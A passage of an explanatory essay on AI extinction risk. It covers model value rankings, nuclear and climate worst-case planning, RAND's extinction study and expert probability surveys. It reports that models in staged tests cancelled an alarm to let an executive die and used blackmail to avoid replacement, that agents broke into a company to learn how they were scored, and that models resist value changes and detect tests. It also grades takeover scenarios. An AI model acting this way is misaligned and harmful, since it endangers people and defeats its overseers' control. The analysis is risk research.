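This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models might favour humans as such or might favour whoever is more intelligent, which in a contest with dogs is the human. Another set of questions separates the two explanations. Two patients are dying of the same illness, and there is medicine for only one. The description gives each patient's species and whether the patient's cognitive capacity is high or low. A human and a chimpanzee with the same label are described as having identical cognitive capacities, and the patients' capacity for suffering is the same throughout.

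| The two patients | American participants | The seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, equal capacity | Favoured the human | All seven had no preference |
| Human with higher capacity, chimpanzee with lower | Favoured the human | Six favoured the human |
| Human with lower capacity, chimpanzee with higher | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference |
| Two humans, different capacities | Leaned slightly towards higher capacity | Nearly all clearly favoured higher capacity |

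In these answers, being human carried no weight by itself. Most of the models also ranked some humans above others by mental ability, much more firmly than people do. If a model applied the same rule to a superintelligence, it would rank it above every human. This is the best evidence so far for Tucker's worry, and considerably better than the argument from factory farms' existing use of AI.

This is still weak evidence about superintelligence, partly because the questions mention two differences between the patients, species and mental capacity, and a model may base its choice on whatever the question makes prominent. Jotautaitė and colleagues don't know whether the models would have responded in the same way to a trait with no moral importance, such as owning a bicycle. They also assume that the models' training data included these questionnaires, and they call their interpretation provisional.

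None of the questions involved a being more capable than an ordinary human. A model that follows Buchanan's view, on which all persons above a threshold have equal moral status, could favour a highly capable chimpanzee over a human with very low capacity and still not rank a superintelligence above people. A model that ranks minds by ability with no upper limit would answer these questions the same way. Telling the two apart would require a question that compares an ordinary adult with a mind far above the human level, and even then a model might answer differently when writing a school essay.

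It is also unclear where the models got this preference. The people in the comparison didn't share it, so the models weren't simply copying the average person. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) reports that the text used to train language models reinforces the value placed on "higher" mental abilities and reflects a tendency to deny that animals have minds. The training text presumably also includes moral philosophy about very similar cases, and the models may have learned from it to give the answer that sounds most principled.

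Other answers follow human custom and have little to do with intelligence. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models complied 59.4 per cent of the time on average. When the sentences were about cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused in 95 per cent of cases. People in Western countries eat pigs and keep dogs as pets, which explains the difference. A ranking by intelligence would not produce it, because pigs are by most accounts at least as clever as dogs.

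The same researchers also tested 17 models on 1,003 everyday statements that treat animals as things to use, such as a remark about a soft new jacket made of pigskin. The models identified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but called only 34 per cent morally wrong. They condemned the use of fur more often than the use of meat (49 per cent against 28), which again roughly fits Western attitudes.

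Rise for Animals is right that AI systems absorb human attitudes to animals. But many of these attitudes are local customs about particular species, and none of those customs would lead a model to farm people. Only a general rule that ranks beings by ability could lead an AI to treat humans as humans treat animals, and the evidence that models have absorbed such a rule comes mostly from one small set of questions.

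### When models can act

A model's behaviour with real or simulated power is more informative than its answers to a questionnaire, which have no consequences for anyone. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025, reports a series of tests of this behaviour. The researchers assigned models from several developers a role at a fictional company, with access to its email, and then introduced an obstacle, such as a plan to replace the model. In the most extreme version, an executive was trapped in a server room that was becoming deadly, and the model could cancel the alarm that would have brought help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

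*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic reported that systems from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. The set-up was highly artificial, since the researchers had closed off most of the harmless options and made the damaging one hard to miss. How often a model takes a harmful action in such a scenario, such as cancelling an alarm, therefore does not indicate how often it would do so in real use.

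The tests are more useful as a counterexample than as a measure of how often models fail. They show that training on human writing, followed by training as a helpful assistant, doesn't guarantee regard for people, because models trained this way still let the executive die. A critic can answer that the models recognised the scenario as fiction and played along, which may well be true of some runs. But a developer would then need a way to be sure that a model never mistakes a real emergency for a story.

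When Anthropic published the tests, it knew of no such cases in real use. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them.

An agent with that motive can break into people's computers without having any opinion of them. It resembles the AI that runs the power grid and optimizes only the reading on its cost meter. This fits Soares's warning about indifference much better than the idea that machines will learn contempt from how humans treat animals in slaughterhouses. The incident is better evidence than any questionnaire because the agents broke into a real company, although nobody died and the agents were far from superintelligent.

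### From current models to a superintelligence

Mazeika and colleagues found mixed trends in whether models treat people better or worse as they become more capable. More capable models were less likely to favour outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, although a few still favoured them. More capable models were also more opposed to changes in their own values. In tests describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models were more averse to the big reversals. The researchers add that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

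The first trend, if it continued, would lead to a gentle superintelligence, and the second to one that people couldn't correct if its makers got something wrong. Both trends come from forced choices given to models that are now old, and neither is much evidence of how a system that could seize power would behave. There is no clear trend in models' views on the treatment of animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to condemn speciesist statements.

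Developers can also change what models say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly of people with profiles from the American census, then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions left out of the training. A company that disliked GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities could presumably train a model to give more equal answers.

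That is encouraging about the fairness of chatbots, but less so about a superintelligence, which could learn what to say about people without caring about them. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that recent models may recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their answers. A more capable system would probably be better at this, so its good results would be less reassuring even though they would matter more.

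The models in these studies also depended on people for their electricity and hardware, and people could switch them off. None had to choose between expanding its own industry and keeping the Earth cool enough for humans to live on. Greenblatt's estimate that AIs would probably have at least a small motivation to keep people alive is about that choice, so giving chatbots questionnaires can't settle whether it is right.

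## When a worst case counts as credible

Nobody can observe how a superintelligence treats people until one exists. Nuclear regulators, emergency planners and climate scientists have a similar problem when they prepare for disasters that have never happened. Over the past seventy years they have tried several ways of deciding which imaginable disasters deserve attention, and some of the early attempts went badly wrong.

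### From possible to probable

An outcome is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if it breaks no law of nature. It is logically possible for an AI to send a question to a probe near another star and get an answer the same afternoon, but it is physically impossible because the signal would have to travel faster than light. Building a Dyson sphere is physically possible. It is far beyond human ability, but an AI that built one would break no law of nature.

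A plausible outcome can also be reached from the present without any absurd steps. An AI adviser might talk a president into giving it command of an army, since presidents do delegate to advisers they trust, but few defence ministries would consider this likely enough to budget for. An outcome is credible when it has a stated mechanism, faces no known barrier, and is likely enough to affect decisions. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it has been credible that an agent could break into a hospital's network while pursuing an unrelated task, and it would be sensible for hospitals to spend money on preventing this. A probable outcome is more likely than not. After the incidents of 2026, it is probable that within a year another developer will have to admit that one of its agents exceeded its permissions.

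How likely an outcome must be to count as credible depends on the stakes. Most people ignore a 1 per cent chance of rain, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. A credible outcome can therefore be improbable, and someone who calls an outcome credible isn't predicting it.

### The maximum credible accident

The US Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) 1962 rule on siting nuclear plants told companies to assume an accident at least as hazardous as "any accident considered credible", and to show that people living nearby would be safe. Companies could ignore anything worse. Mounfield, in *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants*, writes that the industry commonly called the extreme case it had to plan for the "maximum credible accident" until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

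Engineers drew the line by judgement because they had no good way to calculate it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes their attempts. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that an accident in which both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the 1960s one contractor calculated that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could still mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The AEC published neither this estimate nor another that ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion.

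Until 1966, regulators could say that the containment building would hold no matter what happened inside it. Then experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a melting core might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry now had to concede that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was too unlikely to worry about. But one trade organisation opposed research into extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

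Putting numbers on the risk didn't bring agreement. General Electric, which built reactors, estimated that the emergency shutdown system had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing when needed. The AEC's staff estimated the chance at one in 1,000, about 400 billion times higher. Very low figures usually come from multiplying the failure rates of several backup systems, which is valid only if the systems fail independently. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

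The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer had proposed a better approach in 1967. He wanted engineers to study the whole range of accidents and estimate the probability and consequences of each, because the same pipe break can end in a safe shutdown or a release of radiation, depending on what else fails. *Reactor Safety*, a set of lecture notes, summarises his view that separating credible accidents from incredible ones "is not logical".

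American regulators eventually adopted much of this. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement*, 2006). The older method took a fixed list of accidents and calculated their consequences rigorously but their likelihood only roughly, if at all. Probabilistic risk assessment also considers accidents that aren't on the list and traces the sequences of failures that could produce them.

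The first full assessment of reactor risk, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, had flawed calculations and incomplete data. According to the NRC's short history of the project, also titled *Reactor Safety Study*, the commission disavowed the study's executive summary, but the study's reputation recovered after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Wellock notes that the study had identified key weaknesses behind the accident. The study was most useful for showing how things could go wrong, which didn't depend on getting every probability right.

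### Reasonable worst cases and climate storylines

For each danger in the National Risk Register, British emergency planners write a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government defines this in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes have been left out. Under internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation" of the risk, based on appropriate background information.

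Officials then put the scenario into one of five likelihood bands, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. They estimate the likelihood over the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for everything else. They give the pandemic scenario, in which half the population falls ill, a 5 to 25 per cent chance. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, warns that these scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

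Planning for one bad scenario can leave a country unprepared for a different one. Before 2020, Britain planned mainly for pandemic influenza. The Covid inquiry's first report recommended considering a wider range of scenarios for each kind of danger.

AI fits awkwardly into this system. The register's guide lists AI as an example of a chronic risk, a continuous problem that wears a country down over years, and the government assesses chronic risks separately. In reply to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the minister Dan Jarvis pointed to this classification, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The classification suits a slow loss of control much better than a sudden one, which a government might have to deal with in hours. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway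 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps the steps from hazard to harm for each.

Climate scientists use storylines to describe extremes to which they can't assign a probability. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that with very high emissions, global sea level would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. "Likely" in IPCC reports means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so there could be up to a 34 per cent chance of a rise outside that range. The IPCC added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. Its storyline for how this might happen is that Antarctic ice shelves break up early, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland melts faster than expected. A planner building a nuclear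 power station on the coast can use the storyline without knowing its probability, because the station has to stay dry even if the sea rises that far.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does something similar for AI, presenting five scenarios without likelihoods. In the most extreme, Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks while developers race one another. The method dates from 2023, when the office listed all 32 combinations of five uncertainties, each with two extremes, and discarded those that didn't make sense. Experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. This procedure removes incoherent scenarios but can easily let unlikely ones through.

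Official opinion has nevertheless changed. In 2023 the same office wrote that many experts saw an existential threat from AI as having "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised", in a passage quoted by TechRound. Its 2026 report says that without government intervention AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harms. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on possible future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". These statements show that cautious institutions now consider the danger worth planning for, though they don't show that it is probable.

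### Why study unlikely extremes

Most safety engineering depends on learning from accidents. Regulators learned from Three Mile Island which parts of their analysis to trust, and they could apply the lesson to every other reactor. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and after a lasting loss of control, people would be unable to act on what they learned. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) include an "irreversible loss of human control" among the large-scale risks of advanced AI.

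Irreversible disasters therefore deserve attention before there is much evidence about them. Farmer made a related adjustment when he drew a curve of acceptable risk for reactors. He believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to require extra protection against the largest accidents.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had neglected the possibility that warming could lead to societal collapse or even human extinction. They called ignoring worst cases "naive risk management at best and fatally foolish at worst". They also thought that knowing about the worst cases could motivate people to prevent them, as research on nuclear winter did in the 1980s. People who think catastrophic warming is unlikely can still support their proposal to study it. The same reasoning supports studying the possibility of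 an indifferent superintelligence, which would cost much less than building one.

### Expected loss when the probability is a guess

Deciding how much to spend on prevention requires some way of comparing a rare disaster with a common one. The usual formula is:

expected loss = probability × loss

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, each of which would prevent one disaster this year. The first would prevent a flood that has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 deaths. The second would prevent an AI disaster that has a one in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. Its expected loss is 0.0000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 deaths, so the government should choose the second programme.

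The formula is reliable when someone can check the probability. The NRC's inspector general gives the example of 100 reactors running for ten years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of core damage per year. On average, that would lead to one case of damage. If there were five, regulators would have good reason to suspect that the one in 1,000 estimate was too low.

No such record exists for superintelligence, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. If the chance in the example were one in a billion, the expected loss would be only 8 deaths and the government should prevent the flood. We have no observations that could tell us whether the chance is closer to one in 10 million or one in a billion.

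Averaging the guesses doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the most worried person gets. Suppose an official is almost sure that the chance is one in a billion, but gives 1 per cent weight to a colleague who thinks it is one in 100. The colleague's guess adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths, while the official's own guess adds about 8.

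In 2007, Yudkowsky named an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even if the chance that he is honest is minute. Anyone who decides by expected value will lose their wallet unless the probability they assign to the mugger's promise falls at least as fast as the reward grows.

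A warning about AI becomes a Pascal's mugging if it relies on an enormous number of future lives and says that any probability above zero is enough. That argument supports almost any policy. Somebody else can invent a story in which humanity dies because it delayed AI and had no defence against some other threat, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one story to the other. But most prominent warnings don't rely on tiny probabilities. MIRI calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. That claim may be wrong, but critics have to answer it with reasons to think extinction is unlikely.

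Critics also worry that extreme scenarios distract from current harms, such as misinformation, biased systems and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from press articles. Critics claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate public policy, and focuses companies and politicians on the future. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They also point out that many academics and civil-society figures who signed warnings about extinction don't share the executives' interests.

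That is a good answer to the historical claim, but the two problems still compete for resources, because a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both. The best policies help with both problems. One example is requiring developers to test how their agents behave when they have access to real systems.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested whether AI could credibly cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this.

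They asked whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate alteration of the climate, leaving aside whether it would want to. This is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule out extinction by disease. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers called climate alteration a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they weren't sure what an AI would contribute to it. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible.

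They also concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods. It also thinks RAND's standard was too strict, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. After German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction later by any means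 and at any speed. The Dutch expected to live under occupation, however, and people who expected extermination would have more reason to fight on, which weakens the comparison. But an AI could hide its intentions, or it might not have formed any yet.

A larger gap in the study is that all its scenarios involve weapons or sabotage, which partly explains why RAND concluded that extinction wouldn't be plausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. Soares mainly worries about an AI whose own industry makes the planet unlivable while it pursues something else. RAND's researchers thought that overheating the planet would have to be deliberate because the AI would have to conceal it, but an AI that already controlled the economy wouldn't need to. The study is therefore useful evidence about whether an AI could deliberately wipe out humans, but it provides little evidence about whether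 humans could die out as a side effect of an AI's other goals.

Vermeer then rejects shutting AI development down, because he thinks people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He may be right, but his study can't support that conclusion. Weighing benefits against a catastrophe requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and the team didn't estimate that.

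### Four tests for the five outcomes

The history of these methods suggests four tests of whether an outcome is credible.

To be credible, an outcome needs a stated mechanism, a chain of steps that critics can examine one at a time. Fault trees, for example, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones, helped nuclear engineers argue about particular valves and pumps.

There should also be no known barrier that would stop the mechanism. Planners have to check that a barrier would still work in the situation they are worried about. The containment building, for example, might not have worked in a meltdown. Several barriers can also share a weakness. If a company used copies of one AI to supervise another trained in the same way, a flaw in the training could disable both, like the defect in the West German relays.

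An outcome is more than a coherent story when it has a partial precedent, meaning that some of the steps have already happened. There should also be observations that would lower confidence in it. If every possible experiment would leave someone equally worried, their worry doesn't depend on evidence. These two criteria can't replace a probability, but they help planners decide what to take seriously when they don't have one.

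All five outcomes require people to lose control first. Loss of control passes the tests because people could hand over decisions step by step for profit, no law or technology reliably prevents this, and agents have already escaped limits that developers set. Evidence that developers could reliably correct or shut down highly capable systems would lower confidence that loss of control is credible. The grades below assume that people have lost control and that the AI is a superintelligence.

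| Outcome | Mechanism | Known barrier | Partial precedent | What would lower confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The AI takes land and energy and gives no weight to people who need them | None once it can run its own industry | Habitat loss; agents that attacked a company to understand a test | Training that reliably produces lasting concern for people | Credible |
| Elimination | The AI kills people who could stop it or build a rival | Reaching every last person is very hard | Exterminated species; models that let an executive die in a staged test | Capable models that accept shutdown even when they think nobody is watching | Credible for mass killing; plausible for complete extinction |
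| Exploitation | Forced labour until robots are available; no convincing one for permanent farming | Machines do nearly everything more cheaply | Slavery and livestock, whose owners needed labour or meat | Cheap, capable robots | Plausible for temporary servitude; physically possible for farming |
| Captivity with care | The AI cares slightly about people and keeps them alive on its own terms | None known | Zoos and pets; models that rank human lives far above money | Evidence that such concern disappears when models gain power | Credible |
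| Toleration | The AI moves its industry into space and leaves people alone | Its early industry would be on Earth | Deep-sea fish, until somebody wants to mine the seabed | Rival AIs racing to expand on Earth | Plausible |

Displacement, mass killing and captivity with care can all be credible, though they can't all be probable. The choice between displacement and captivity depends mainly on whether an AI would care enough about people to accept the small long-run loss from sparing them.

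Farming has many precedents, but it gets the lowest grade because nobody has explained what a superintelligence would want from living humans. The worst case for someone who thinks suffering is worse than death is therefore much less credible than the worst case for someone who fears extinction.

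## Estimates of how likely the extreme outcomes are

Displacement or mass killing could be called credible whether the chance is 1 per cent or 40 per cent. Many people have estimated the chance, and in the autumn of 2026 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about these estimates.

### Huang's zero and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. He told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world (Hindustan Times, *‘0 per cent chance’*). When the journalist Ezra Klein asked him that same month about Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

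Hinton answered in the Guardian in October that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In August he had told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability.

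So Hinton agrees with Huang that his own estimate isn't a scientific measurement. Huang's zero isn't one either, and taken literally it is a much bolder claim. An estimate of 10 per cent can rise or fall as evidence comes in, but an estimate of exactly zero can't change, because new evidence multiplies the old odds and zero times anything is zero. Huang presumably meant that the chance is too small to worry about.

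The two men were also talking about different periods. When Hinton gave his range on BBC radio in December 2024, he was speaking of human extinction within three decades. If the risk is the same every year, at r, the chance of a disaster within n years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For this to reach 10 to 20 per cent in 30 years, r has to be between about 0.35 and 0.74 per cent. Over the four years to 2030, that adds up to between 1.4 and 2.9 per cent. On this reading Hinton and Huang are only a few percentage points apart about 2030, which is still a large disagreement when everyone's life is at stake. (The risk is unlikely to be the same every year. It could be lower until someone builds a superintelligence, or higher in the next few years if progress is very fast.)

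Reports of the same estimate can differ even on which outcome it refers to. Scribner describes Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of societal collapse, while Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. A collapse that left six billion people alive would count only under Scribner's description.

Hinton himself has added to the confusion. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September, he agreed that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. At that rate, the risk over three decades would be 27 per cent, well above his usual range. He might think most of the danger lies in the next ten years, but more likely he isn't doing this arithmetic, since he told the same programme that "nobody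 knows how to estimate it".

### Figures from people inside the industry

On 9 September, Evan Hubinger publicly supported Jacob Coxon, a former colleague who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems share human values, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). This was the source of the *Newsnight* question. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also gives ten years in its text, but its summary says "this decade", a period of only about four years.

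*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates from others, along with their conditions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His figure is a forecast of what will happen only if he also expects neither of these.

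Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high, meaning that nobody should accept it. His estimate and Irving's come from a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. The interviews show that serious people inside the companies hold these views, but not how many of their colleagues do.

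Christiano, who argued with Soares about whether an AI would spare people, gave no number. He sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His statement is vaguer than Hubinger's about probability but clearer about the outcome, a loss of control that people might survive.

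### What AI researchers say when someone asks all of them

Surveys avoid some of these problems by putting one question to many people. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group for which Katja Grace has led four surveys since 2016 (AI Impacts' *FAQ*). In her main question about the worst outcomes, which sets no deadline, she asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

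The 2,778 researchers who took part in October 2023 had all published at leading AI venues, and 1,321 of them answered this question. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. For example, five answers of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 70 per cent would have the same median and a mean of 17.6 per cent.

Grace's team carried out the next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. On the same question, the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent.

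Headlines about experts doubling their estimate would be misleading. The mean rose by only two points, and the median can jump when a few people change their minds, because most people answer in round numbers. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10 per cent. If two or three dozen of them had answered 5 instead, the median would have been below 10. A safer summary is that about half of the researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a one in ten chance, and 26 per cent gave them at least one in four.

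Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

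Forecasts of AI's progress depend even more on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between the answers to two such questions in the previous survey.

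Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 didn't respond, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits that can be looked up for people who didn't respond, such as where they work, but not about their opinions on extinction. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

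Self-selection can greatly affect estimates. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference between the audience's answers and those of AI researchers to who chose to attend.

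A researcher can also think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster later and still worry more about present problems such as deepfakes. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent saw false information as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

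### Forecasters, and panels that ask about other disasters

AI researchers know how AI works but have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, brought the two kinds of expertise together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included 80 experts on particular risks and 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions about politics and economics. FRI defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' median was 3 per cent.

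The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with little success. FRI then arranged a second, smaller exchange between people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's was 20 per cent. But many of the sceptics seem to have expected trouble to come slowly. They gave a 30 per cent chance to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, much closer to the worried group's 40 per cent.

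Drawing on podcast interviews, *Why They Disagree* similarly finds that optimists and pessimists about extinction seldom disagree about current facts or about whether extinction would be bad. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy agree on the current state of AI but differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

FRI now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and checks their predictions as the dates arrive. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Such an event would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive. Bloomberg calls the panel the best such effort it knows of. It thinks AI probably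 won't kill us all, but finds the odds disturbingly high.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, FRI tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, FRI tournament | 2022 | The same | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
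| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| More than 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | Reported in 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without new safeguards | 10% |
| 103 AI researchers, Cybernews | October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* puts the MIT figure beside Hinton's 10 per cent and remarks that not all estimates are as alarming as his. The percentages are the same, but the MIT experts' threshold is a disaster thousands of times smaller than Hinton's. For comparison, Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The Cybernews poll reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* used the word "catastrophe", which respondents could take to mean almost anything from a financial crash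 to human extinction.

None of these surveys has separate questions about displacement, elimination, exploitation, captivity with care and toleration. AI Impacts combines extinction and permanent disempowerment in one answer. A world in which AI keeps eight billion people in comfortable captivity would count as a bad outcome in its survey, but not in FRI's tournament, where all of them would count as survivors. So the surveys can't show whether experts fear extinction more than permanent captivity, and they provide no evidence about the farming of humans.

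The chance that misaligned AIs seize power is probably much higher than the chance that they do so and humans go extinct as a result. Greenblatt estimated a 25 per cent chance of extinction if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. Someone who accepts that estimate and gives such a seizure a 10 per cent chance should give extinction by that route only 2.5 per cent. That person could consistently answer "10 per cent" to AI Impacts' question and "2.5 per cent" to a question about everyone dying. A newspaper that reported the first answer as the chance of extinction would give a figure four times too high.

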